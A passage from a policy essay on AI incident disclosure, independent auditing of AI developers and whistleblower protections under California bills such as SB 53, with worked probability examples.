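Disclosure can help attackers if it describes an unfixed flaw in detail, which is why OpenAI told the software's maker privately. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. A law can similarly require firms to send sensitive details to a regulator and give the public a less detailed account. The facts most relevant to concentrated power, such as how many people can run a model without guardrails, would be of little help to attackers if the firm left out names.

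Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A firm can mislead readers while publishing only true statements, by choosing which ones to include. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for also containing almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees.

Common formats for disclosure would help. O'Reilly's *You Can’t Regulate What You Don’t Understand* compares AI disclosure to accounting, where regulators could not do their job if every company reported its finances differently. But accounting rules work partly because auditors check the accounts. Suppose a firm runs 30 safety tests and five fail. If the firm chooses which ten results to publish, it can hide all five failures. An auditor who picks ten at random has an 89 per cent chance of finding at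 least one.

Disclosure rules could also increase concentration. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm with $50 million in sales, but 0.05 per cent for a firm with $10 billion. Revenue thresholds like California's solve much of this problem by exempting smaller firms. They work less well for internal deployment, where compute would be a better test because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers.

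Voluntary disclosure can put a firm at a disadvantage. The reported EU investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which published detailed accounts. If the firms that disclose the most attract the most trouble, others will disclose less. METR knew that its own report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and this affected some of its drafting choices. Requiring every large developer to disclose would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but only if someone can detect violations.

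### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor can ask for information a firm would rather not publish, but in a voluntary inquiry the firm sets the terms. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited the team back twice and, except where the report notes it, redacted little that mattered to the report's conclusions. Another firm may be less cooperative, and METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies.

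A legally required audit could remove some of that dependence. Firms would pay a levy, a public body would choose the auditor, and the auditor could decide which records to see and report any redaction it disputed. California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December that would strengthen SB 53, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He also supports SB 27, a much stricter bill that would go beyond disclosure by delaying the use of new models in AI research.

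Few people can do such audits, and AI companies hire many of them. Among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Auditors who work inside a firm for years may also come to share its outlook, so a law should probably require them to rotate. It should also limit what auditors tell ministers, who might want to use a new hacking capability themselves.

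Even a good auditor may miss a secret order that leaves no obvious record, but an employee who received it would know. SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who report dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

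That leaves out most of the people who might discover a plot. Suppose 200 of a firm's 5,000 employees have such jobs, and three employees, chosen at random, learn that an executive is secretly changing a model. The chance that the law covers at least one of the three is about 12 per cent (1 − 0.96³). California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation, but an executive's private use of a powerful model may not break any law. A legislature that wants employees to report abuses of power should also protect engineers, contractors and security staff, and let them go directly to a regulator instead of through a channel the firm runs.
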